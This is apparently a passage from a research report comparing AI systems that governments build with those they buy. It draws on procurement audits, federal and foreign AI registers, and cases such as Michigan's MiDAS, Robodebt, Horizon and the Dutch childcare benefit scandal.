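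British councils seem to have similar problems. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity workers, focusing on services for children with special educational needs. One said councils were "at the mercy of vendors" when they wanted changes to a product. Participants said that councils had no shared way of talking about error rates and rarely discussed them. They also described staff pasting sensitive case notes into public chatbots, which involves no purchase to review.

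### Federal agencies have the same shortage

The US federal government has far more money and staff than any city, but its buyers reported the same difficulty. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a Government Accountability Office report, examined 13 AI purchases by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration. Auditors also interviewed officials at the Department of Commerce. Officials at all five agencies said that limited access to technical experts, such as data scientists and software engineers, made AI harder to buy.

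The auditors' cases suggest that more experts would have solved some of the problems and not others:

| Purchase | What went wrong | Would a technical expert have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs software for assessing benefit claims | Officials struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor | Yes |
| Disaster agency software that finds damaged buildings in aerial images | The agency lacked the rights to share the results with state and federal partners | Partly, alongside a lawyer |
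| Disaster agency tool that helps write local hazard plans | The agency could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award | Probably not |
| Maven, which analyses military imagery | Early contracts set no clear requirements, so officials could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables | Yes, if the department had been willing to wait |

FEMA, the disaster agency, knew it wanted the planning tool tested. But a new contract would have taken too long, and the existing one it used left little room for terms about AI. Officials at Veterans Affairs said an ordinary contract could take two years to award. An expert who joins midway through a rushed purchase may see what is missing but be unable to add it.

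Agencies also failed to record what their staff had learned. FEMA officials noticed that the damage software struggled to tell different types of homes apart, and expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record, so colleagues using the same contract elsewhere might never have found out. Veterans Affairs abandoned a tool that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in survey answers because it did too little to justify its cost. The department didn't record any lessons from that either, although it was buying other AI for suicide prevention. None of the four agencies whose purchases GAO examined required staff to record such lessons.

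Two projects went better. Maven's managers later built teams that included computer scientists and testing specialists, wrote firmer requirements into new contracts, and gave several vendors small contracts to try their products before committing to a large one. GSA offers federal employees a choice of AI models through a service called USAi. It runs the same tests on the models and repeats them over time. Its officials wanted to know whether each new version was worth its often much higher price.

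GAO did not measure whether agencies with more experts got better systems. It relied on what officials told auditors, and officials tend to mention staff shortages more readily than their own mistakes. The 13 purchases are not representative. But GAO chose Defense and Homeland Security partly because they were relatively experienced at buying AI, so less experienced agencies are unlikely to be better off.

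### After the contract is signed

Government agencies may know little about the work they pay for. One state agency hired a marketing company to advertise its social services, and asked researchers to check that the online ads weren't widening gaps between groups in who signed up for help. The agency employed experts in marketing and social services but nobody with a technical background. The researchers describe the case in *As Government Outsources More IT, Highly Skilled In-House Technologists Are More Essential*, an opinion article written for Communications of the ACM soon after 18F closed.

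The agency didn't own the data on its campaign. It saw a dashboard that the contractor had built, and had to ask for a spreadsheet if it wanted anything else. Each question about the spreadsheet required another request. The researchers spent months analysing a year-long campaign named after one method of bidding for advertising space before the contractor mentioned that the campaign had used a different method throughout. Only one person at the company had known, and nobody had written it down.

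The agency wanted to know whether the advertisements were reaching different groups evenly. A competent analyst with the data can answer that by sorting the results by group. But the agency couldn't specify the analysis and had no idea how much work it involved, and its contractor was reluctant to go beyond the original agreement without clear instructions. When the agency tried to collect the data itself, its staff lost records while merging tables, and some figures were wrong by a factor of 1,000.

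The researchers eventually found that the advertisements had not reached groups evenly, and proposed an experiment to measure the imbalance properly. The contractor declined to give them access to the advertising accounts, so only the contractor could have run the experiment. The contractor had also been changing its bids by hand and running experiments on top of live campaigns without keeping records, which made past results hard to interpret.

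To deal with its dependence on one supplier, the agency considered buying a data analysis product from another, mainly because the product came with access to the seller's engineer.

An analyst on staff would have known which data to ask for, merged the tables correctly and spotted the missing documentation, but couldn't have forced the contractor to open its accounts without a clause in the contract. The case involves one unnamed agency, and the researchers who describe it were arguing for more government technologists and don't give the contractor's side. They say a lack of staff who can read code or query data also slowed the discovery of errors elsewhere, including one in several states' Medicaid renewal software.

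Some cities have checked the systems they bought. The vendor of one city's gunshot-detection software neither shared any evaluations nor explained how to do one, so city staff devised their own measures. Four of the 19 employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed had evaluated systems themselves, while seven thought this was the vendor's job. Leaving evaluation to vendors would save cities work, but vendors have the most to lose from a bad result.

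### What the federal rules ask of buyers

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees how federal agencies are run, set out how they should buy AI. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), also known as M-25-22, applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from the end of September 2025 and to older contracts that they extend after that date. It contains both firm requirements and advice:

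| What agencies are told to do | How firmly | Who would have to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Bring together officials from purchasing, IT, law, privacy and other fields | Must | Any manager, if the agency employs such people |
| Decide early whether the system is likely to have high-impact uses | Must, as far as practicable | Staff who know how officials will use the output |
| Include terms on data, ownership, privacy and changing suppliers | Must | Lawyers and buyers, with technical advice |
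| Test products before choosing one | Must, as far as practicable | Technical staff |
| Secure the right to monitor performance regularly | Must | Lawyers to get the right, technical staff to use it |
| Use the agency's own data in independent evaluations | Must | Technical staff and caseworkers |
| Keep that data hidden from the vendor | Should | Technical staff |
| Make vendors undo updates that fail to meet performance standards | Encouraged | Technical staff to set the standards |
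| Decide in advance what would end the system's use | Should, where practicable | Managers, with performance figures |

The federal government calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. A companion memo requires extra safeguards for high-impact AI, including human oversight and a way for people to appeal, according to the National Law Review.

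The most valuable demand concerns test data. The benefits agency in the example would collect past claims whose outcomes it knew, keep them from the vendor so the vendor couldn't tune the software to them, and run the software on them. It could then fill in the table of flagged and cleared claims for its own claimants. It would need caseworkers who could say which claims had been fraudulent, and someone who could choose a fair sample, run the test and interpret the result.

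OMB lets agencies leave testing to the vendor if they monitor it closely and get results detailed enough to check or reproduce where practicable. This saves agencies the work of running the software, but they still need most of the expertise, because a person who can spot a flaw in somebody else's test could probably have designed a decent one.

The requirement to test products before choosing one is weak, because an agency without testers can argue that testing isn't practicable. GAO lists such testing among the practices that OMB only encourages. OMB also exempts common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors, if they have substantial uses besides AI. The AI features in office software, which city employees found hard to refuse, may therefore fall outside the federal rules too.

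OMB's requirement to bring experts together helps an agency that has left its technologists out of purchasing decisions, as British departments often did, but not one that has no technologists. The memo added no new posts in a year when thousands of technologists were leaving the government.

### Borrowing the expertise

Most towns will never employ a statistician to test AI products, and it would be wasteful if each did. They can share experts, pay for independent tests, work with a university or copy a good contract.

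The GovAI Coalition is the cheapest option. Besides the fact sheet, it offers contract language that obliges vendors to plan for AI failures, fix them and let the buyer monitor performance. Cities mostly pick the terms they like. These materials give a small city questions it wouldn't have thought of, but not staff who can interpret the answers. Employees in smaller cities were also less likely to know that such help existed. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify products based on fact sheets alone, and suggest that members also share their experience with products they have bought. That could be more useful than any vendor's disclosure, since a city that had used the software for a year could report how often it had been wrong.

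Independent testing would go further, and several city employees wanted a trusted body to vet products. Buyers already rely on outside certificates for data security, but Kuehnert and colleagues note that no comparable ones exist for bias or for how well a system suits its purpose. Officials at the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that universal tests didn't exist yet because AI systems vary so much.

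A certificate would also leave out the base rate, which is the share of claims that are fraudulent. An independent laboratory could confirm that the fraud software catches 90% of frauds and clears 90% of honest claims, but the agency would still have to use the base rate to work out that 84% of the software's flags would be wrong. This calculation takes much less work than testing the software, and one numerate official could do it for every product the agency buys.

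Universities have also helped some American cities evaluate AI pilots. Johnson and colleagues found that talking to researchers often prompted the cities they interviewed to join peer networks or revise their rules. A participant in the British study who sat on a local government innovation group said that councils working with universities were moving faster. But councils with the staff and money for a partnership may have moved faster anyway, and speed is a poor measure of whether a council chose well.

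Outside help can also teach staff to do a task themselves. During the pandemic, state agencies had to match records from different programmes to find children who qualified for summer food benefits, and knew they were missing too many. A researcher behind the advertising case, then working at a non-profit, coached agency staff to clean and match the data with the tools they already had. The work needed some experience but no deep expertise, and it needed access to the data, which the state agencies had and the advertising agency didn't.

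Standard contract terms can secure that access, but few contracts contain them. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and classed 77% of the provisions as boilerplate, while 5.3% concerned transparency and 2.4% fairness and accountability. Counting provisions is a crude test, since one well-written right to audit a system could protect a government better than ten vague promises of fairness. But some of the contracts run for a decade or more, so governments can go without an omitted right for years. Governments that share a contract save money on negotiating it, but any omission affects all of them.

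GSA now has a standard clause for contracts involving large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause lets the government run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend its use at any time. Vendors must report within seven days any material change that makes the model noticeably more biased, less safe or less accurate. The law firm Wiley adds in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause overrides conflicting terms in a vendor's own agreements. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how agencies use it.

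Agencies still need people to run the assessments that the clause allows. They also depend on vendors to notice and admit when a model has got worse, unless someone working for the agency measured how well it worked at the start. The clause covers only language models, so it doesn't apply to fraud scores built with older statistical methods or to many of the systems that already help decide who gets benefits.

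## Do public registers show that in-house AI systems are better governed?

US federal agencies must publish a yearly list of how they use AI, called the AI use case inventory. Since 2024 it has recorded who built each system and what the agency did to test and oversee it, so it comes closer than any other source to a direct comparison between AI that governments build and AI they buy. So far it does not show that either kind is better governed, mostly because of how agencies fill it in.

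### Who builds federal AI

OMB, which compiles the inventory, has published two totals for 2024. The *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses at 37 agencies on 17 December, of which 227 were "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting", the labels for the riskiest uses at the time. Four agencies had not yet reported. By 23 January 2025 OMB had added the Department of Justice (240 uses), Transportation (66), Education (54) and the National Credit Union Administration (16), which brought the total to 2,133. Justice was the only one of the four with high-risk uses, and its 124 raised the high-risk total to 351.

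The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries, 69% more than the full 2024 list. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the increase at 105%, but it compared the new list with an incomplete version of the 2024 list. Even the 69% figure overstates the growth in use, because some of the new entries were for existing uses. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the whole increase. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman attributed the jump to research uses that the agency had not listed before.

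Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, worked out who built the systems, counting only the entries that had to answer the question:

| Who built it | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency staff alone | 32% | 34% |
| Outside companies alone | 35% | 37% |
| Both | 12% | 26% |
| No answer | about 20% | under 3% |

The government's own summary was more favorable. In *AI in Action*, Martorana (2025) wrote as federal chief information officer that agencies had developed about half of their AI in-house. She used the shorter list and did not explain her calculation. Ignoring the blanks and counting joint projects as in-house gives 55% for 2024 from the figures in the table, so she may have done something similar.

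The share of joint projects more than doubled in a year, but a change in the question's wording probably explains much of the increase. Das and colleagues traced 425 uses for which agencies answered the question in both years, and the proportion with some in-house involvement rose from 60% to 77%. Agency staff may have taken over some of the work on these systems, but who originally built them can't have changed. In 2024 OMB asked whether a system was developed under contract or in-house. In 2025 the option for outside work became "purchased from a vendor", and an agency that had paid a company to write custom software alongside its own staff might not have called that a purchase.

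Most entries in the 2025 list lack information about who built the system, because OMB required it only for systems in a pilot or in regular use. Brookings found that outside companies were involved in 63% of the systems with this information, and in 72% of those in regular use. Among systems still moving toward regular use, in-house and contracted work were about equal. Brookings suggests that agencies may have become more capable recently, or that they can build a prototype but need a company to make it work at scale. Another possible explanation is that products that arrive finished spend less time as pilots.

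### The riskiest systems

Outside companies have a larger role in high-risk AI than in federal AI overall. According to Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems*, vendors alone developed more than half of the 227 high-risk systems on the first 2024 list. Agencies did not name a builder for another 60, so vendors alone built at least two thirds of the systems with a known builder. The equivalent share for all 2024 uses was about 45%.

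Agencies had no access to the source code for at least 105 of the 227 systems, and did not say whether they had access for another 60. They had no documentation of the data used to train and evaluate at least 25 of the systems. The Veterans Health Administration, for example, was acquiring a commercial algorithm to predict chronic diseases, and reported that it was unclear how the company had obtained the veterans' medical records used to develop it.

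This is good evidence that agencies give up control when they buy systems, but weaker evidence about how well they govern the systems they have. An agency that writes its own software has the code even if nobody reviews it, and an agency without the code can still test a product on its own cases. Vendors told Gizmodo that a scorecard describing a model's data and methods should usually be enough. That position suits companies with trade secrets, but it isn't absurd.

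Many in-house systems must also have lacked complete documentation. According to Das and colleagues, agencies had built about 32% of the systems in the 2024 entries themselves, but only 17% of all entries reported complete documentation.

Martorana also reported that by December 2024 agencies had completed impact assessments (written studies of whom a system could harm and how) for more than 80% of high-risk uses and obtained independent evaluations for more than 70%. For nearly half of the rights-impacting uses, people could appeal against the result or opt out. She did not break these figures down by who built the system. The figures also leave out the Justice Department, which had 124 high-risk uses, more than a third of those on the full list. If it had assessed none of them, the share with an impact assessment would fall to about 52%.

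### Answers that depend on the agency

The inventory doesn't give systems permanent identifiers, so they are hard to track from year to year. Das and colleagues matched entries by title, scored the remaining pairs for similarity and checked likely matches by hand. They linked 1,332 uses across 2024 and 2025, then compared answers only where the rules required an answer in both years.

They found that whether information appeared or disappeared had little to do with the system. On four questions, including what data a system used and whether the data identified individuals, the Justice Department supplied 89% of the answers that were new in 2025, and Veterans Affairs accounted for 84% of those that disappeared. In 2024, Veterans Affairs had listed diagnoses, laboratory results and social history among the data used for its Care Assessment Needs Score, and had named race, sex, age and socioeconomic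 status as factors in the model. A year later it left those answers blank, with no sign that the score had changed.

The safeguard questions show the same effect on a larger scale. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an independent tally of OMB's 2025 file, counts 445 systems as high-impact, the label that replaced the two earlier ones. Only 37 had a completed impact assessment and only 16 had an established appeal process. About 71% of the entries had no answer to either question.

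These numbers look worse than they are, because only high-impact systems in regular use had to answer. Das and colleagues' percentages imply that there were about 227 of those (by coincidence, the same number as the first high-risk total for 2024). Of these, 102 did not answer the question about potential harms, including 94 at Veterans Affairs. Still, at most 16% of the systems that had to report an impact assessment had completed one, compared with Martorana's figure of more than 80% a year earlier. The drop probably reflects a change in which agencies reported, rather than lost assessments. Veterans Affairs, which had 145 of the 227 high-risk uses behind her figure, stopped answering, and Justice, which she had not counted, mostly reported that its safeguards were in progress.

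Some of the gaps have since closed. Agencies had until April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place for high-impact systems or stop using them. Das and colleagues note that after the deadline, Veterans Affairs completed its answers for most uses and moved the rest into categories that did not require answers. OMB's yearly file does not show either change.

OMB also changed the questions, and the public file shrank from 62 fields in 2024 to 36 in 2025. OMB dropped the questions about documentation, access to source code, and whether a system could act without human involvement. It added questions about operator training and fail-safes. Fewer required answers were blank overall, so the list improved in some ways. But the 105 high-risk systems without source code were the inventory's clearest evidence of lost control, and the inventory no longer shows whether that number has risen or fallen.

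How much an agency must disclose about an AI use now depends on how the agency labels it. Of 272 linked uses that were high-risk in 2024, 44 lost the equivalent label in 2025, so agencies no longer had to report safeguards for them. Agencies labelled 28 of these "not high-impact", which required no explanation, and gave none for 18. The Justice Department used the same sentence to justify all 32 of its systems in a category for uses that are presumed high-impact but judged not to be. Veterans Affairs described two lines of ultrasound scanner as producing the same output but classed only one as high-impact.

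### A table that nobody has published

Nobody appears to have published a table that sets who built each federal system against testing, impact assessments and appeals. The closest thing is AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, a copy of the 2025 entries for the 115 high-impact systems whose agencies filled in a vendor's name. It includes the builder and the state of the appeal process. Leaving out four systems with no stated builder and one that was purely in-house, the rows add up like this:

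| Appeal process | Bought from a vendor | Contractors and agency staff together |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 6 | 8 |
| In progress | 54 | 2 |
| Not applicable, or ruled out by law | 9 | 17 |
| No answer | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 75 | 35 |

An appeal process exists for 23% of the joint systems, which had in-house involvement, and 8% of the purchased ones, but this gap mostly reflects which department bought the most. Justice has 55 of the 75 purchased systems. It had no established process for any of them and reported nearly all as in progress. Homeland Security is the only other agency with more than a handful of both kinds of system, and it had an appeal process for a larger share of its purchased systems (five of 14, or 36%) than its joint ones (five of 20, or 25%). These numbers are small enough that the difference could be chance, but so could any advantage for in-house work within a single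 agency.

The column for who built each system is unreliable too. Two Homeland Security agencies use Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app that relies on technology from the Japanese company NEC. Customs and Border Protection listed it as bought from a vendor and said an appeal process was not applicable. Immigration and Customs Enforcement listed it as a joint effort with an appeal process in progress, and said it used the app through Customs and Border Protection.

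This list includes only entries that name a vendor, so it can't be used to assess purely in-house systems. A researcher could use OMB's full file instead, sorting the roughly 227 high-impact systems in regular use by builder and counting how many had each safeguard within each agency. Removing those with blank answers would leave about 125. Nearly three quarters of the high-impact systems outside Veterans Affairs belong to Justice and Homeland Security, and Justice gave much the same answers for all its systems. Homeland Security may be the only large agency whose answers vary enough for a comparison, and it has 55 high-impact systems in total.

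Even a complete table would be hard to interpret, since agencies do not choose at random what to buy. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) found that agencies had built in-house 52% of their analytical AI, which makes predictions from data, but 15% of their AI that interprets images. The second group includes face recognition and the scanners that search travellers for threats. Vendors would therefore look worse in the table if these tools are harder to make safe or to appeal against, and better if extra public attention has pushed agencies to add safeguards.

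Missing answers could make in-house systems look better governed than purchased ones. The people who built a system can describe its data and tests from memory, while an official who bought one has to ask the vendor, so a well-filled entry may show only that the person filling it in had the information to hand. On the other hand, the most common purchases barely appear. In 2025 OMB moved everyday commercial AI into a separate file and did not ask agencies how they oversee it. In that file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot. Some agencies also withhold details for security reasons. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* (2025) says it left out some information that was sensitive for law enforcement, and the FBI's entries for licence-plate readers name the vendor only as "AI Service Provider".

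Agencies also report on themselves, and in 2023 GAO told 15 of them to correct or complete their inventories. Entries can also be out of date. FedScoop reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had listed a translation tool, used in immigration interviews, as not yet deployed. The agency's updated list in 2026 gave the tool's start date as June 2025. While the tool was listed as in development, the agency did not have to name its builder or describe any safeguards.

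An agency's answer about appeals can change even when the system does not. In 2024 Homeland Security reported that people affected by its Hurricane Score, which could lead to stricter or looser requirements for an individual, could contest the result through an established process. In 2025 it reported that the law precluded appeals. It did not explain the change, and it retired the score in 2026. The score's row in the table therefore depends on whether the researcher used the 2024 or the 2025 file.

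### Canada and the UK

Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025, with 409 systems from 42 federal organisations. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, found a more even split than in the United States:

| Who built it | Share of Canadian systems |
|---|---|
| Government staff | 43.3% |
| Vendors | 38.1% |
| Open-source projects | 6.1% |
| Other or unspecified | 12.5% |

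Canada's in-house share is higher than the American one, but the two aren't strictly comparable. The Canadian figure covers every system on the register, including the 44% still in development, the stage at which American agencies also do more of the work themselves. Microsoft built 46 systems, around 30% of the vendor-built total, so Canadian departments that buy AI may not have many suppliers to choose from.

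The register has fields for a system's purpose, users, data sources, builder and vendor, and for any personal data involved. It has none for testing, impact assessments or appeals, so nobody can use it to compare how well in-house and vendor-built systems are governed. Das and colleagues also found little in the written descriptions about how staff learn to use the systems or what they do when a system is wrong. Some entries for vendor-built systems barely specified the data or users, including those for Darktrace, a commercial security product, and for software that detects prohibited items at airports. But nearly a quarter of all the entries did not specify their data practices, and many others gave only phrases such as "internal documents".

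Canada has some of the missing information in the impact assessments that a government directive has, since 2019, required departments to complete before they use an automated decision system. Matching those assessments to the register would show whether in-house systems were more likely to have one. This would work only for systems that help make decisions about people. Most systems in the register do not, since 86% of the entries are for internal use, often to save staff time. The government is due to publish a second version of the register by the end of 2026. Das and colleagues expect it to overwrite the first, as in the United States, unless each system gets a permanent identifier.

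The UK collects more information about each system but covers far fewer systems. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that central government departments must complete for certain algorithmic tools, and that some councils and health bodies also use. The template has fields for whether an outside supplier was involved, what it did, how the public body chose it and what access it has to government data. Other fields cover human review, risks, impact assessments and appeals. A single record can therefore contain all the information needed for the missing table.

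Nobody seems to have tallied the supplier information in the records. Castellacci found 141 records in August 2026, with no way to download them together, and used them only as a source of examples. He classed a Department for Work and Pensions tool for sorting possible fraud cases as built in-house. He classed HMRC's digital assistant as bought, along with the face check in One Login, the identity system that replaced Verify. These few cases fit the American pattern, in which agencies often build their own predictive tools and buy tools that interpret images.

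The answers are in free text, so a researcher would have to read all 141 records and decide what counted as a proper test or a real right of appeal. This would be tedious but feasible, and it would avoid one weakness of the American data, in which each agency decides what "established" means. The other weaknesses would remain, because departments write their own records and can keep them brief, and the 141 tools are spread over so many public bodies that any one body would have very few of the same kind to compare.

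## Have systems built by governments harmed fewer people than those built by vendors?

The registers can't show whether in-house systems are safer, but courts, auditors and public inquiries have examined a few failed systems in much more detail than the registers provide. Three of the best documented ran on vendors' software: Michigan's unemployment fraud system, the UK Post Office's Horizon, and the software that renewed public health insurance in 29 American states. Governments designed three others themselves: Australia's Robodebt, a disability budget formula in Idaho, and the Dutch tax authority's risk model for childcare benefits.

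The government-designed systems harmed about as many people as the vendor-built ones. The label "vendor-built" is also imprecise, because in Michigan the vendor coded rules that officials had written.

### Who wrote Michigan's rules

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. MiDAS compared what benefit claimants had told the agency with the wages their employers had reported. When the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer within 10 days online, or 14 by post, it recorded them as having committed fraud. It could also record fraud when claimants did answer, because some of the multiple-choice answers led to that finding even if the person said the mistake was unintentional.

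MiDAS then issued demands for the money plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and intercepted the tax refunds of people who didn't pay. Patti Jo Cahoo, who says she never saw the questionnaire, owed $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. In her lawsuit, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", or fixed chains of rules, and could not tell whether anybody had meant to mislead the agency, so it could not distinguish fraud from a mistake.

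FAST Enterprises, a software company, adapted its off-the-shelf product for the agency, but the agency supplied the logic trees, and one of its managers testified that the agency alone controlled them. The state had also hired a consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, to advise on fraud and manage the project. CSG thought the agency's staff were too reluctant to accuse people and suggested removing some of the innocent explanations from the questionnaire, which the agency did. The agency ignored CSG's recommendations that MiDAS only propose decisions for an examiner to review and that the questionnaire say plainly that it was about fraud.

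Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had once run the agency and later headed its policy unit, testified that he had recommended against using the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, turned off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recorded in 2021 that she was still defending the automatic findings a month later. The federal Department of Labor had written that an automated system may not decide that someone committed fraud, and she replied that her staff could find no such limit in the rules.

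The state then reviewed the fraud cases that nobody had appealed. The results are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency first decided | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Cases reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
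| Both | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

Decisions in cases that went to an investigator were reversed less often, although the system may have referred different kinds of cases. But 44% were still reversed, which is a very high rate for decisions that a person had looked at. Staff used the same logic trees as the computer, so a reviewer who followed the rules would often have reached the same wrong answer.

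According to the state, most people whose fraud findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The injustice was mainly the accusation and the penalty. The agency refunded $20.8 million. In January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS went live, a court approved a further $20 million for a class of about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

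Lists of AI scandals tend to omit these details. The AI Incident Database's *Fast Enterprises* page names the company as the developer of MiDAS, so anyone using the list to compare vendors with governments would count MiDAS against the vendor. But in 2019 the federal appeals court rebuked state employees for blaming the software when they had been "implementing, overseeing and continuing" the programme, according to the Sugar Law Center's *Seeking Accountability For Victims of Unemployment Insurance Fraud Scheme* (2019), written by the claimants' lawyers. The database page also puts the number of people falsely accused at over 34,000. That seems to be the number of reversed cases that the computer decided alone, which counts cases as people and leaves out investigators' mistakes. The agency's own figure is about 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public (2023).

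### The same arithmetic in Australia

A government department in another country made one of Michigan's errors without a vendor's help, which allows an unusually clean comparison. Michigan employers reported wages by the quarter, but the agency paid benefits by the week. CSG had recommended spreading a person's earnings evenly across the quarter when neither the employer nor the claimant gave better information. For example, someone might earn $1,300 a week for five weeks, lose the job and claim benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. The employer would report $6,500, which averages $500 a week over 13 weeks, so the person would seem to have worked through all eight weeks on benefits.

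The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) reported that this averaging was the reason for 72% of the reversals it had made by May of that year. By then, the Department of Labor had disallowed the practice.

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services also averaged people's income, dividing the yearly figure in their tax records by 26 fortnights. Somebody who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights on benefits. The department asked people to disprove these figures, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, and if they couldn't, it sent them a debt notice. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 mismatches a year between tax records and reported income, whereas the new scheme, which became known as Robodebt, sent out about 20,000 letters a week.

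The department designed the scheme itself. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that the Department of Social Services had received internal legal advice in 2014 that averaging was not consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year left out this advice. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

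Robodebt lasted more than four years, until November 2019, while MiDAS's automatic fraud findings lasted 22 months. Robodebt should have been easier to stop, because an agency that owns its software can change it without renegotiating a contract. Two cases are very weak evidence about which kind of system is stopped sooner, and Michigan was also overseen by a federal department that could tell it when it was breaking the rules. In Australia only the courts could play that role for the national government, and the department running Robodebt avoided them for as long as it could. From 2017 tribunal members ruled that debts based on income averaging were invalid. The department didn't appeal, so the rulings stayed unpublished, and it kept sending debts to other people. It conceded only when Deanna Amato took her case to the Federal Court.

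### Horizon, where the vendor mattered most

Horizon, the accounting software in British post offices, wasn't strictly an automated decision system, but it sometimes showed money missing from branches that had lost nothing. The government-owned Post Office made the subpostmasters who ran those branches cover the shortfalls, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

About 1,000 people faced prosecution in the Post Office Horizon scandal, and all but 50 to 60 were convicted, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*. More than 10,000 are seeking redress, according to Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*. These figures come from the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025), which covers harm and compensation. As of July 2026, the inquiry had not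 published its findings on who was responsible.

Computer Weekly traces Horizon to a 1990s private finance deal between the government and ICL, a British company that became part of Fujitsu, and reports that warning signs went unheeded during the negotiations. Fujitsu ran the system and employed the engineers who understood it. Those engineers knew that it had bugs, and the inquiry found that Post Office officials "should have known" about them. BTW Media, a trade publication, notes that Fujitsu did not prosecute anybody but controlled technical evidence on which the prosecutions depended. For years the Post Office wrongly denied that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely.

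The Post Office case is the reformers' strongest. If the Post Office had employed engineers with access to Fujitsu's error logs, they could have compared a disputed shortfall with the known bugs before anybody went to court. But it hired a firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, in 2012, and ended their contract in 2015 after they found faults in the system. Employees who found the same faults might have had no more effect.

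The law made it easier to ignore such faults. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless somebody shows otherwise, so a subpostmaster had to cast doubt on software that only the other side could inspect. BCS (2025), the professional body for computing in Britain, has called for a review of that presumption, which would have applied equally to a system the Post Office had written itself.

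In 2019, 555 subpostmasters won a High Court ruling that Horizon had been unreliable. The Court of Appeal began quashing convictions in large numbers in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024. In June 2026 a committee of MPs was still urging ministers to clear one compensation scheme's remaining claims by the end of the year, the Morning Star reported in *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

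### Secret formulas and a harsh law

Governments can be as secretive as companies about software they own. Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for care, and in 2011 its health department changed the formula that set the budgets. Some people's budgets fell by as much as 30%. When their lawyers asked how the formula worked, the department said it was a trade secret.

The case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, became a class action for about 4,000 people. Once the court made the department hand over the formula, an expert found that it rested on a small set of past records, because the department had thrown out most of its data as incomplete or implausible. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was too unreliable to use as it stood, and that people had no proper way to challenge its results. Although the department could build a formula itself, apparently nobody there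 was responsible for finding faults in it. This may be more common in small in-house teams than in companies, which have customers who might complain.

The Dutch tax authority developed its own model to score applications for childcare benefit, and from 2013 it sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for review. The tax authority trained the model on past cases, and for some years one of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported that the officials received the files without any reason for the score, so they had little basis for challenging it.

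The model probably did less damage than the law it was used to enforce. Parents who couldn't document a small part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that interpretation of the law until October 2019. The tax authority also treated whole groups of parents as suspects because they had used the same childcare agency. More than 40,000 parents have since qualified for compensation, but nobody knows how many of them the model had picked out. In a 2017 memo, a lawyer at the authority advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate a group of parents, but her managers set the memo aside. Journalists, two members of parliament and the parents' lawyers exposed the affair, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

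### An error in 29 states

The American health insurance error is the case where government technologists did most of what reformers hope for. Medicaid is public insurance for people on low incomes, which states run under federal rules. Once a year, each state must check whether a person still qualifies. It must first try to do this with data it already holds, a step called *ex parte* renewal, and may send a form only if that fails.

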